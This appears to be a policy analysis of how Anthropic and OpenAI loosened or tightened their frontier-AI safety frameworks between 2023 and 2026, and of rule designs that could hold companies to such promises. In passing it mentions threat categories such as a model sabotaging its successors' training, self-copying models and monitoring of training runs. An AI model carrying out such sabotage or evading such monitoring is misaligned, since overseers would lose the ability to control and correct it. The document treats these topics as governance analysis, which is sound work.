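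Anthropic called this a minor revision in its log of updates. It may have changed little in practice, because the security plans Anthropic published in October 2024 included temporary access to weights and approval by more than one person, which would hinder any insider. But Anthropic described those plans as non-binding, so the revision fails a measure-level test even if the company's defences stayed the same. Anthropic named no replacement and gave no reason in the log entry, leaving the details to the policy's changelog.

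### What version 3.0 took away

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of its policy. The largest change was dropping its broad promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had not yet paused under this promise, so the change removed no safeguard in use. Protection fell on the broad baseline, because the company no longer commits to stopping if it cannot make a future model safe.

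Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise was competition. This is a serious reason, but the old escape clause already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if rivals were careless, so it is not obvious why it also had to drop the promise. Williams and Freund answer that to use the clause, Anthropic would have had to argue that its model added little to the risk, and would have been tempted to do so even when this was false. They think it is better to drop the promise openly and explain why.

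The change was also only a partial repeal. Anthropic still promises to adopt stronger safeguards if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead, the situations in which the argument from competition is weakest. That would help its case under a softer rule. But a Belgian judge would probably ask for evidence that an actual pause would have left the company unable to do safety research, and for some account of the alternatives. Williams and Freund suggest two that would impose little burden: minimum staffing for safety goals, and a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability.

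Anthropic's old policy would eventually have required a more capable model to have what the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, which protects weights against theft by state-level attackers. Version 3.0 of the policy recommends this level to the whole industry but does not commit Anthropic to it. The existing ASL-3 protections remain.

According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that meeting ASL-3 had already taken great effort and that still higher standards, such as Security Level 5, are not currently possible. The second argument is a good reason not to promise Level 5, but it has little bearing on Level 4. Level 4 may also be very expensive, in which case Anthropic could have promised to reach parts of it by set dates. The security research Anthropic has launched under its Roadmap is useful but does not yet stop a foreign government from stealing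 a model.

**The AI research threshold.** Anthropic's old policy had two thresholds for AI research ability. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified and reduced the most immediate risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. A model reached the higher threshold if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 keeps only the higher threshold, which it defines as fitting two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

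Anthropic removed a threshold just as its models were approaching it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

That does not show bad faith, since a threshold nobody can measure is a poor trigger. But the usual response to uncertainty about a danger is to prepare the safeguard early, and Anthropic had started to do so. It had promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day. The new policy adds a category for "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with access to sensitive systems might manipulate how its successors are trained. When a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic will describe the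 model's capabilities and its own monitoring. This duty overlaps with much of the old one, but it is weaker because Anthropic has to describe the risk rather than show that it has reduced it.

**Missing risk categories.** Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear risks and the references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed only as a capability under assessment. Anthropic's policy gives no reason for these removals, so they fail even a lenient test of reasons. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to consider catastrophic harm from these sources unlikely. For cyber operations, that view would look doubtful by September, when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical.

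### What it added, and the versions since

The new Risk Reports are an improvement. They cover every public model and internal models that Anthropic thinks could pose significant additional risks. Each report estimates the overall risk and explains why the company decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier developer that explains such decisions in a structured way. They also value the Roadmap, because in the old policy Anthropic promised standards for future models without defining them or saying how it would meet them.

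These additions are harder to treat as equivalent to what Anthropic removed. Suppose a report concludes that a model's risk is unacceptably high but that releasing it is still better than falling behind. Anthropic should have stopped under the old promise, but the new policy allows it to publish the report and release the model. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the public reaction that a pause would. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. An outside reviewer must examine a report only if the model is highly capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.

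Some of the later versions tightened the policy:

| Version | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Clarifies the AI research threshold and confirms that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit | Roughly neutral |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and guarantees it regular briefings | Stronger |
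| 3.3 (May 2026) | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and refines updates on individual models between reports | Unclear |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Gives fewer employees unredacted Risk Reports | Weaker internal scrutiny |

In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified its research threshold. Some readers had thought a model would reach it by doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic said it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. If researchers' work accounted for half of that progress and extra computing power for the rest, doubling their productivity would speed up progress by only 50%. A threshold based on overall progress is therefore harder to reach. Anthropic says this is what it had always meant. If so, the commitment didn't change, but someone who had relied on the other reading would see it as looser.

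The new sentence about pausing adds no protection, because the company was already free to pause. Version 3.2 adds some, because the trust can now obtain an outside opinion that Anthropic's managers might not have wanted. Anthropic says the revised weapons threshold in version 3.3 tracks the danger better, but this claim is not enough to determine whether more or fewer models would reach the threshold.

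### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the baseline for the company's revision of April 2025. The main differences are:

| | 2023 | 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A tracked risk that could block a release | Usage rules and investigations of misuse | Weaker |
| Releasing highly capable models | Risk after safeguards must be "medium" or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Less definite |
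| Versions tested | Fine-tuned for each type of misuse | Versions that rarely refuse, with fine-tuning where attackers could do it | Weaker |
| Models that can survive and copy themselves | Critical | Under research | Weaker |
| Critical level for exploiting unknown software flaws | Across all software projects | In many well-protected critical systems | Stricter |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Weaker |
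| Emergency drills | Recommended at least yearly | Continuous attack testing instead | Replaced |
| Models acting against instructions | Evidence of alignment required at Critical | Some safeguards required at High | Stricter |
| Careless rivals | No exception | OpenAI may relax its safeguards on certain conditions | Weaker |

In 2023 OpenAI gave persuasion its own risk scale. A model rated "high" could write content as persuasive as that of a person capable of changing opinion across a whole country. One rated "critical" could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI said would make it "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". OpenAI could not sell a high-rated model until safeguards had reduced its risk to medium.

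OpenAI said it removed the persuasion category because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI had used a similar definition in 2023, when it included persuasion. The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. That argument makes sense for political advertising and ordinary propaganda, but less so for the critical level, because no election law would protect people from a model that could persuade almost anyone to do anything.

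In place of the category, OpenAI pointed to a ban on using its products to manipulate political views, limits on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Some of these measures are newer than the 2023 framework and so could count as replacements. But they control how people use a model after its release, whereas the old rule could stop the release.

OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 lists "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers, alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control (OpenAI). The company had dropped a related danger from its formal documents thirteen months earlier. The new listing would restore the old protection only if a high rating can again block a release.

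**Highly capable models.** OpenAI's 2023 rule against releasing models above "medium" risk applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Before the revision, OpenAI could therefore already release a highly capable model if its safeguards worked well enough, for instance by limiting access to trusted customers. Fortune made the change sound larger than it was by reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above medium.

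Under the old method of checking this, testers repeated the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. A model that refused every question about pathogens would score well, even if an attacker could get around the refusals in an hour. In 2025 OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and decided to assess each safeguard separately, which is probably a better test. Its measures include how often skilled attackers defeat the safeguard.

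But the new standard does not specify how small the remaining risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, praises the new framework's clearer structure and greater attention to misaligned models, but objects that it sets no required level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment". Both judgements seem right. OpenAI improved its method but gave up a fixed limit that it could have kept.

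In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models without safeguards that had been fine-tuned, or given extra training, for each kind of misuse. It would test before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. In the 2025 text, OpenAI calls for testing a version that hardly ever refuses, and adds that testers should match the access attackers will have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

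The reasoning holds for criminals who can only chat with a model, since they cannot retrain it. But a thief who steals the weights can, and fine-tuning also reveals abilities that ordinary prompts miss. A model with its refusals removed may still do less than it could after more training, so the less demanding test is only a partial replacement. OpenAI also cut back its promise to test during training, which it now does when its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. It justified automated tests partly by the faster pace of releases, which is also a reason to keep checking.

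### OpenAI's practice since August 2026

Under the 2025 framework's own pause commitment, if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls.

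OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and restarted its largest run on 28 August. Other Astra work continued under the new controls. Four days after the restart, the company confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were already sufficient for release.

OpenAI therefore slowed down considerably without halting everything. It can argue that the duty to halt did not apply while the rating was uncertain, and that it had specified the necessary safeguards by the time the rating was certain. The framework does not require anyone outside the company to confirm that the new standard is good enough, so OpenAI could end a required halt by writing a weak standard.

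In practice, OpenAI's safeguards became stronger during these weeks. The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for the company's most capable models, whereas the old system concentrated on the runs rated riskiest (OpenAI). If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. These changes count in OpenAI's favour on an outcome-level test, although Astra is also more dangerous than the models the old system monitored.

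OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to the 2025 framework by early December. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and the company was working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's November paper, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes isolated environments for research, close monitoring of internal models and protections against misuse after release. The company could reverse these practices without breaking its framework. Making the safety documentation a binding requirement would be the clearest tightening so far.

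### The index of July 2026

The broadest criticism came from the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers for the institute's summer index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

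Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public documents and also on a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Axios points out that the panel included several prominent researchers who are very worried about advanced AI, among them Stuart Russell and David Krueger. That worry may have made them stricter graders, but anyone can check claims about how a text changed.

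The texts support the claim more strongly for Anthropic, which removed its general promise, than for OpenAI, whose change is better described as a weakening than an elimination. OpenAI must still halt at Critical, but it added the exception for when rivals are careless and no longer classes models that can copy themselves as Critical.

For Google DeepMind and Meta, the panel's finding, as Axios reports it, answers only the second of the four questions. It does not cover which passages changed, why the companies changed them or what they added in return. Google DeepMind had already written in February 2025 that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on what other organisations did, so a weaker pause commitment, compared with that version, would remove a promise that was already conditional. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the same index, so it must have gained on other companies overall,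 whatever happened to its pause commitment. The finding is good reason to suspect that both companies weakened their commitments, but it is not enough to judge whether either could justify doing so.

### Why the reviewers and GovAI disagree

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, reached a milder conclusion about Anthropic. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but they became more positive after studying it. They stress that Anthropic "is not lowering any of its existing mitigations". Their conclusion and the panel's can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other.

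| What counts as the baseline | What version 3.0 did |
|---|---|
| Safeguards in use in February 2026 | Left them in place |
| Promises about future models | Removed the general pause and the commitment to stronger security |
| What Anthropic does if rivals' behaviour is unclear | Replaced a high level of safeguards with a lower one |

GovAI bases its reassurance on the first baseline, while the panel bases its criticism on the second. Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic weakened its future commitments, so the two sides disagree little about the facts. Belgium's Constitutional Court did not have to choose between the baselines in the Brussels case, because a drafting mistake had let the stricter stage take legal effect before parliament postponed it.

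The third baseline comes from Williams and Freund's analysis. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. When every rival is known to be careless, both policies could lead to the same result. But when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is common, the old policy favoured stronger safeguards and the new one favours weaker ones.

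Even on the second baseline, people can disagree about the size of the loss. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Anthropic will one day build a model it cannot make safe. Someone who thinks the company would have kept its promise to pause in 80% of such cases will conclude that dropping the promise lowered the chance of a pause by 40 percentage points, while someone who thinks 10% will put the loss at 5 points. Williams and Freund are closer to the lower estimate, since they already thought a pause unlikely.

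That is a fair way to estimate harm, but it works poorly for enforcing promises, because if reviewers discounted every commitment a company seemed unlikely to keep, the least trustworthy companies would find it easiest to withdraw theirs. Under a one-way rule, reviewers should count a written promise in full at the second step and consider whether it was realistic at the third, when the company has to give its reasons.

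Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The panel's finding five months later is consistent with that worry but cannot confirm it, because OpenAI made its main changes ten months before Anthropic's revision.

### Results

The strict rule in this table requires equivalent protection for anything lost. The softer rule also accepts a well-supported and proportionate reason.

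| Change | Strict rule | Softer rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Testing every six months instead of three | Fails | Borderline, because a shorter extension would have met the need |
| Wider escape clause | Fails | Unclear |
| More insiders excluded | Fails on paper | Unclear, since practice may not have changed |
| General pause commitment dropped | Fails, but passes if only safeguards in use count | Arguable, because the competition is real but its effects are unproven |
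| Stronger future security made a recommendation | Fails, but passes if only safeguards in use count | Doubtful, because the reasons do not rule out a partial commitment |
| Lower AI research threshold removed | Fails, with a partial replacement | Arguable, because the threshold was hard to measure |
| Nuclear, radiological and cyber references removed | Fails | Fails, because the policy gives no reason |
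| Risk Reports and Roadmap added | Passes | Passes |
| Versions 3.1 and 3.2 | Pass | Pass |
| Version 3.3 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fewer staff see full Risk Reports (version 3.4) | Fails | Depends on the explanation in the changelog |
| **OpenAI** | | |
| Persuasion no longer tracked | Fails | Doubtful, especially for the critical level |
| New condition for releasing highly capable models | Arguable, because the method improved but the fixed limit went | Probably passes |
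| Less testing of fine-tuned versions | Fails, with a partial replacement | Arguable for models whose weights stay secure |
| Exception for careless rivals | Fails | Arguable, because the clause has conditions but no outside check |
| Stronger monitoring since August 2026 | Passes | Passes |
| **Google DeepMind and Meta** | | |
| Pause commitments weakened or removed, according to the index | Probably fails | Unclear without the companies' reasons |

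## Would a one-way rule discourage ambitious AI safety promises?

A strict one-way rule would have blocked many of the revisions that Anthropic and OpenAI have made. But if the rule had existed in 2023, the companies might never have made the promises they later weakened. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the Anthropic rewrite he led, Karnofsky (2026) says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had shared the view, common among his critics, that any loosening is dishonourable.

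The argument against a one-way rule has five steps:

1. Early safety promises are guesses about technology that does not exist yet.
2. A wrong promise is costly if the company cannot undo it.
3. Developers foresee this.
4. They therefore promise less.
5. The public loses more from the missing promises than it gains from the firmness of the rest.

The first two steps are fairly well supported, and the third and fourth are partly supported. The fifth is the weakest, and Karnofsky's own account gives some reasons to doubt it.

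### Early promises are guesses

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs. The company expected passing a capability threshold to produce clear evidence of danger that it could use to persuade governments and other developers to act. Instead, it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". It switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological misuse was low. Nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

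Some promises require much less guesswork. A company can promise to publish its test results or brief its board without knowing what its models will be able to do in 2028.

Other guesses were wrong in ways that people pointed out at the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they could not protect model weights from state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and that they dismissed him. Karnofsky also doubted that companies could do this if powerful AI came soon. But he assumed that they knew their own limits better than he did and would push back on anything unrealistic. A one-way rule would have given them a stronger reason to push back, so some of the drop in ambition would have come from more accurate forecasts.

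### The cost of being stuck

By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach thresholds that called for protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. He says the goal was so daunting that it stopped motivating people. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the models reached the thresholds late.

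Karnofsky contrasts this with the goal of making models resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. That goal was difficult but achievable, and it led researchers to prioritise filters for dangerous content and many departments to cooperate on running them. He compares the two kinds of goal to running a 5K, where he gets a faster time by trying for a personal record than by trying for a world record.

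The old policy also put pressure on the company's judgement, because crossing one of the higher thresholds would have forced a costly pause or slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. His testimony supports the policy rewrite he was defending, but it is more believable because such an admission about safety assessments is awkward for a company to publish.

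A commenter on Karnofsky's post, aysja, objected that Anthropic had relieved the pressure by removing the consequences, which left it free to release dangerous models. aysja thought the pressure cast doubt on whether the company could govern itself at all. Karnofsky replied that unhealthy pressure does not imply a failure of governance, since people often feel pressure not to admit mistakes. He added that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives. This only partly answers the objection, because an outside judge with no stake in Anthropic's revenue would feel much less of this pressure, whatever its source. The second step therefore supports outside judgement as much as it supports letting companies revise their promises.

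### Would developers promise less?

Karnofsky's remark about a less ambitious policy is the most direct evidence for the third and fourth steps, but it has limits. He was defending his own rewrite, and he was describing advice he would have given, not what the company would have decided. He joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, long after it wrote its first policy. But he was reacting to public disapproval, which is much milder than a binding rule. If disapproval alone would have made him more cautious, a legal ban on loosening would probably have had a larger effect.

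Anthropic's later behaviour is better evidence. After its experience with promises that were hard to withdraw, it made fewer firm ones. For example, in February 2026 it was already arranging an outside review of its first Risk Report, but it promised such reviews only for models above a very high capability threshold. Karnofsky explains that a commitment that took effect later was less likely to be one the company regretted for lack of a suitable reviewer. This is under-pledging, much as a country might set its tariff ceiling above the tariff it charges. The public still benefits from the extra reviews, but only for as long as Anthropic chooses to arrange them.

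There is also evidence against the fourth step. Anthropic continued to make bold promises while some of its employees described the policy as binding. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) quotes the company as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A one-way rule might not have deterred this promise if it won enough trust and attracted enough recruits to be worth the risk, but probably would have if the people who wrote it always expected to be able to change it.

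### Is the loss larger than the gain?

Suppose a company that can revise freely makes ten equally valuable promises, keeps six and eventually drops four. Under a strict rule, it makes fewer promises but keeps them all. Whether the strict rule leaves the public better off depends partly on what the four dropped promises were worth.

| Value of each dropped promise | Total value without the rule | Promises needed under the rule to match it |
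|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| A quarter of a kept promise, because it prompted useful work | 7 | 7 |
| Minus a quarter, because people relied on it and lost out | 5 | 5 |

If the dropped promises were worthless, the rule helps as long as the company still makes more than six promises. It helps more if the company keeps using some safeguards it no longer promises.

According to Karnofsky, the promises that Anthropic dropped did little good and did some harm by distorting its planning and risk assessments. If he is right, the public would have lost little had a one-way rule deterred the company from making them. His main example of success, resistance to jailbreaks, comes from a promise that the company kept.

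In 2023, nobody could reliably tell which goals were achievable and which were impossible. Karnofsky says he supported very demanding goals partly because some that looked unachievable might turn out to be possible. A cautious company might have left out the jailbreak goal along with the impossible ones, which would have been a real loss. The fifth step therefore depends on whether a rule can deter bad guesses without deterring useful ones.

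A pause commitment is harder to value, because it might do nothing for years and then matter enormously. Karnofsky does not believe any frontier company would pause for long because of a policy like this. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic since he wrote were too short to contradict this.

### The case for holding companies to their word

Habryka makes a comparison with his own website. Suppose he assures a user that the site's privacy policy forbids sharing private messages with third parties, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The user would reasonably feel deceived, even though the policy always had a clause letting him change it.

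He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the safety policy tied the company's hands. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a written exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger scolded a critic for saying that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger now replies that he was explaining where the policy drew its lines, not promising that they would never move.

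The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Anthropic used the apparent firmness of its commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. He says the company also used those commitments to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. If he is right about regulation, the promise may have displaced something better, as in the last row of the table.

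Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He said the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look more ironclad than they were, which showed "pretty poor judgement". He accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation, saying the company had meant its example to make similar laws easier to pass.

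Karnofsky guesses that there is some truth in the complaints, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who made important decisions because of it. Asking for specifics is fair, since much of Habryka's evidence is his own memories of private conversations, and nobody has measured how much people lost by relying on the policy.

Karnofsky is less convincing when he answers the charge that Anthropic can change its promises at will. He points out that he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. The delay shows that Anthropic found the change difficult, but outsiders had no formal way to object before it took effect, and no rule specified which reasons for the change would have been bad enough to block it.

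The two sides disagree most about how people should react to a loosened promise. Karnofsky wants them to judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption against it, because companies that fear admitting mistakes will not correct them. Mowshowitz answers that public anger enforced the promises. He has a point, since little else enforces a voluntary promise. A formal review could provide some enforcement and still let a company explain an honest mistake.

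Not all the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy regardless of the consequences. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and said the company should never have published it. He would presumably accept the fourth step, that a stricter standard produces more modest promises, and welcome that result. Outsiders could at least plan around modest promises that a company kept, and governments might learn from them sooner how little companies will do voluntarily. Karnofsky makes a similar argument for the new policy, which he thinks sends regulators the true message that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

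### Five designs

A good design would protect people who rely on a promise without punishing a company heavily for an honest mistake. Each of these five has a precedent and an obvious weakness:

| Design | Precedent | Likely way around it | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm floor with separate, revisable goals | WTO tariff ceilings, Anthropic's current policy | Set the floor very low and call anything costly a goal | An auditor who compares practice with the floor |
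| Loosening only with reasons and equivalent protection | Belgian standstill test, French wetlands ruling | Write vague promises, or exaggerate what the replacement does | An outside reviewer with access to confidential evidence |
| Time-limited exceptions | France's 2026 pesticide law | Renew the exception repeatedly | A technical agency, like Anses in France |
| Conditions tied to rivals | Trade agreements, the clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic | Claim that a rival is careless or that its safeguards are unknown | A body that can inspect several developers |
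| Legal minimum | Labour rights in the EU–South Korea agreement | Lobby for a low minimum, or comply only on paper | A regulator, with appeal to the courts |

A policy can combine a floor with goals, roughly as Anthropic's current policy does with its ASL-3 protections as the floor and its Roadmap as the goals. This design discourages ambition the least, because a company that misses an unrealistic goal suffers only embarrassment. Karnofsky thinks that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are still a strong incentive to meet goals. Mowshowitz agrees that goals help, but expects them to do little once a company no longer wants to meet them.

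The design does almost nothing to address critics' concerns about pausing, because a company would either list a pause as a goal, outside the floor, or omit it. Anthropic's board can also lower the floor, so the floor is not yet a one-way rule. Fixing that would require an outside body to approve any reduction.

A safeguard that began as a goal could also become part of the floor once it had worked for, say, a year. Vietnam similarly had three years before its ratchet clause applied. The delay would let the company try a safeguard without being bound to it at once. The company might still abandon a good safeguard just before the year ended, in which case it should have to publish its reasons.

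Karnofsky writes that "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". The Belgian test has much the same aim, but it starts from a presumption against loosening, which he rejects. He also describes a mild constraint of this kind at Anthropic, which published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. When staff later considered changing the company's filters or exempting customers from them, colleagues often pointed out that the next update to the report would have to explain why. Karnofsky thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk but still left the company some flexibility. This is one insider's impression, but it suggests that a duty to explain can influence decisions even without a penalty.

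Requiring equivalent protection is riskier. A company might promise to pause until it builds a certain safeguard, then find that the safeguard is impossible. It may have nothing equivalent to offer, and a strict rule would hold it to the pause. A softer rule could let the company withdraw the impossible part of its promise if it proved that part was impossible and kept whatever it could achieve.

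A company could also avoid the rule by keeping its promises vague. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, and says it could have defined them to make compliance easy. It decided against this because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A strict one-way rule would make such easy definitions much more tempting, so a reviewer should also check whether a new definition weakens what the company had led people to expect.

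Finding a reviewer may be the hardest part. Karnofsky notes that reviewers would see highly sensitive information and that a company would struggle to rebut an unfair verdict without revealing secrets. Many Anthropic employees also have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the work. He thinks government agencies probably won't want to comment publicly on one company's practices. These obstacles are also reasons for somebody other than the company to choose and pay the reviewer.

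Temporary exceptions suit problems that a company can fix quickly. For example, a short extension would have covered Anthropic's late round of tests in 2024, and the original promise would then have taken effect again automatically.

Temporary exceptions suit long-term problems less well. Protection against state-backed hackers could take years to develop, so a company would need repeated renewals, which the rule might cap, as the French law does. Some decisions are also irreversible. A company that releases a model's weights under a one-year exception cannot get them back when the exception expires.

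Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic had used its old escape clause, nobody would have been alarmed, and other developers would have learned that they could drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Requiring outside approval and a fixed end date for any exception would reduce this danger, because a company could not grant itself an exception or let it run indefinitely.

A company can promise to be as careful as its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company would do as well or better if all its competitors were "transparently doing the right thing". A one-way rule would hardly discourage ambitious promises of this kind, because a company can promise a great deal on a condition it never expects to be met. For the same reason, outsiders should not give such promises much weight.

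Karnofsky describes Anthropic's clauses as a way to signal intentions, not a robust solution to the coordination problem. He doubts that the main problem is mistrust among developers who would all prefer to be careful, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. A mutual promise cannot help with a company that would rather overtake the others than have everyone slow down.

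Anthropic often cannot see what its rivals are doing, so it matters what the rule requires in cases of doubt. A stricter version would keep the stronger safeguards in place until an outside body confirmed that a rival lacked them. Critics would get a promise that still applied when information was poor. But Karnofsky warns against having to pause for lack of evidence about competitors, because the company could make a large sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea. A developer might accept this default for manageable safeguards but refuse it for a pause.

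**A legal minimum** prevents a company from protecting itself by promising little, which the other four designs still allow. The EU's agreement with South Korea did this for basic labour rights. A legal minimum also applies to competitors within the law's reach, which weakens the argument that a careful company will fall behind them.

One commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that the EU code of practice already contains something similar. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks to be acceptable. Because each company makes that judgment itself, the code sets a minimum for the process more than for the level of protection.

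Karnofsky reports that policymakers find it much easier to require practices that developers already follow. He originally hoped that voluntary commitments would become a floor for regulation. Turning those commitments into law could bring back the ratchet effect. A leading company might not mind if the law made its safeguards compulsory, since its rivals would face the same cost, but a company struggling to keep up would have a reason to hold back. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by basing the minimum on an independent assessment of the danger instead of on the best current practice.

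Even a well-designed minimum would leave everything above it voluntary. In early 2026 Karnofsky saw no sign that lawmakers were close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses, so the most demanding promises would still need one of the other designs.
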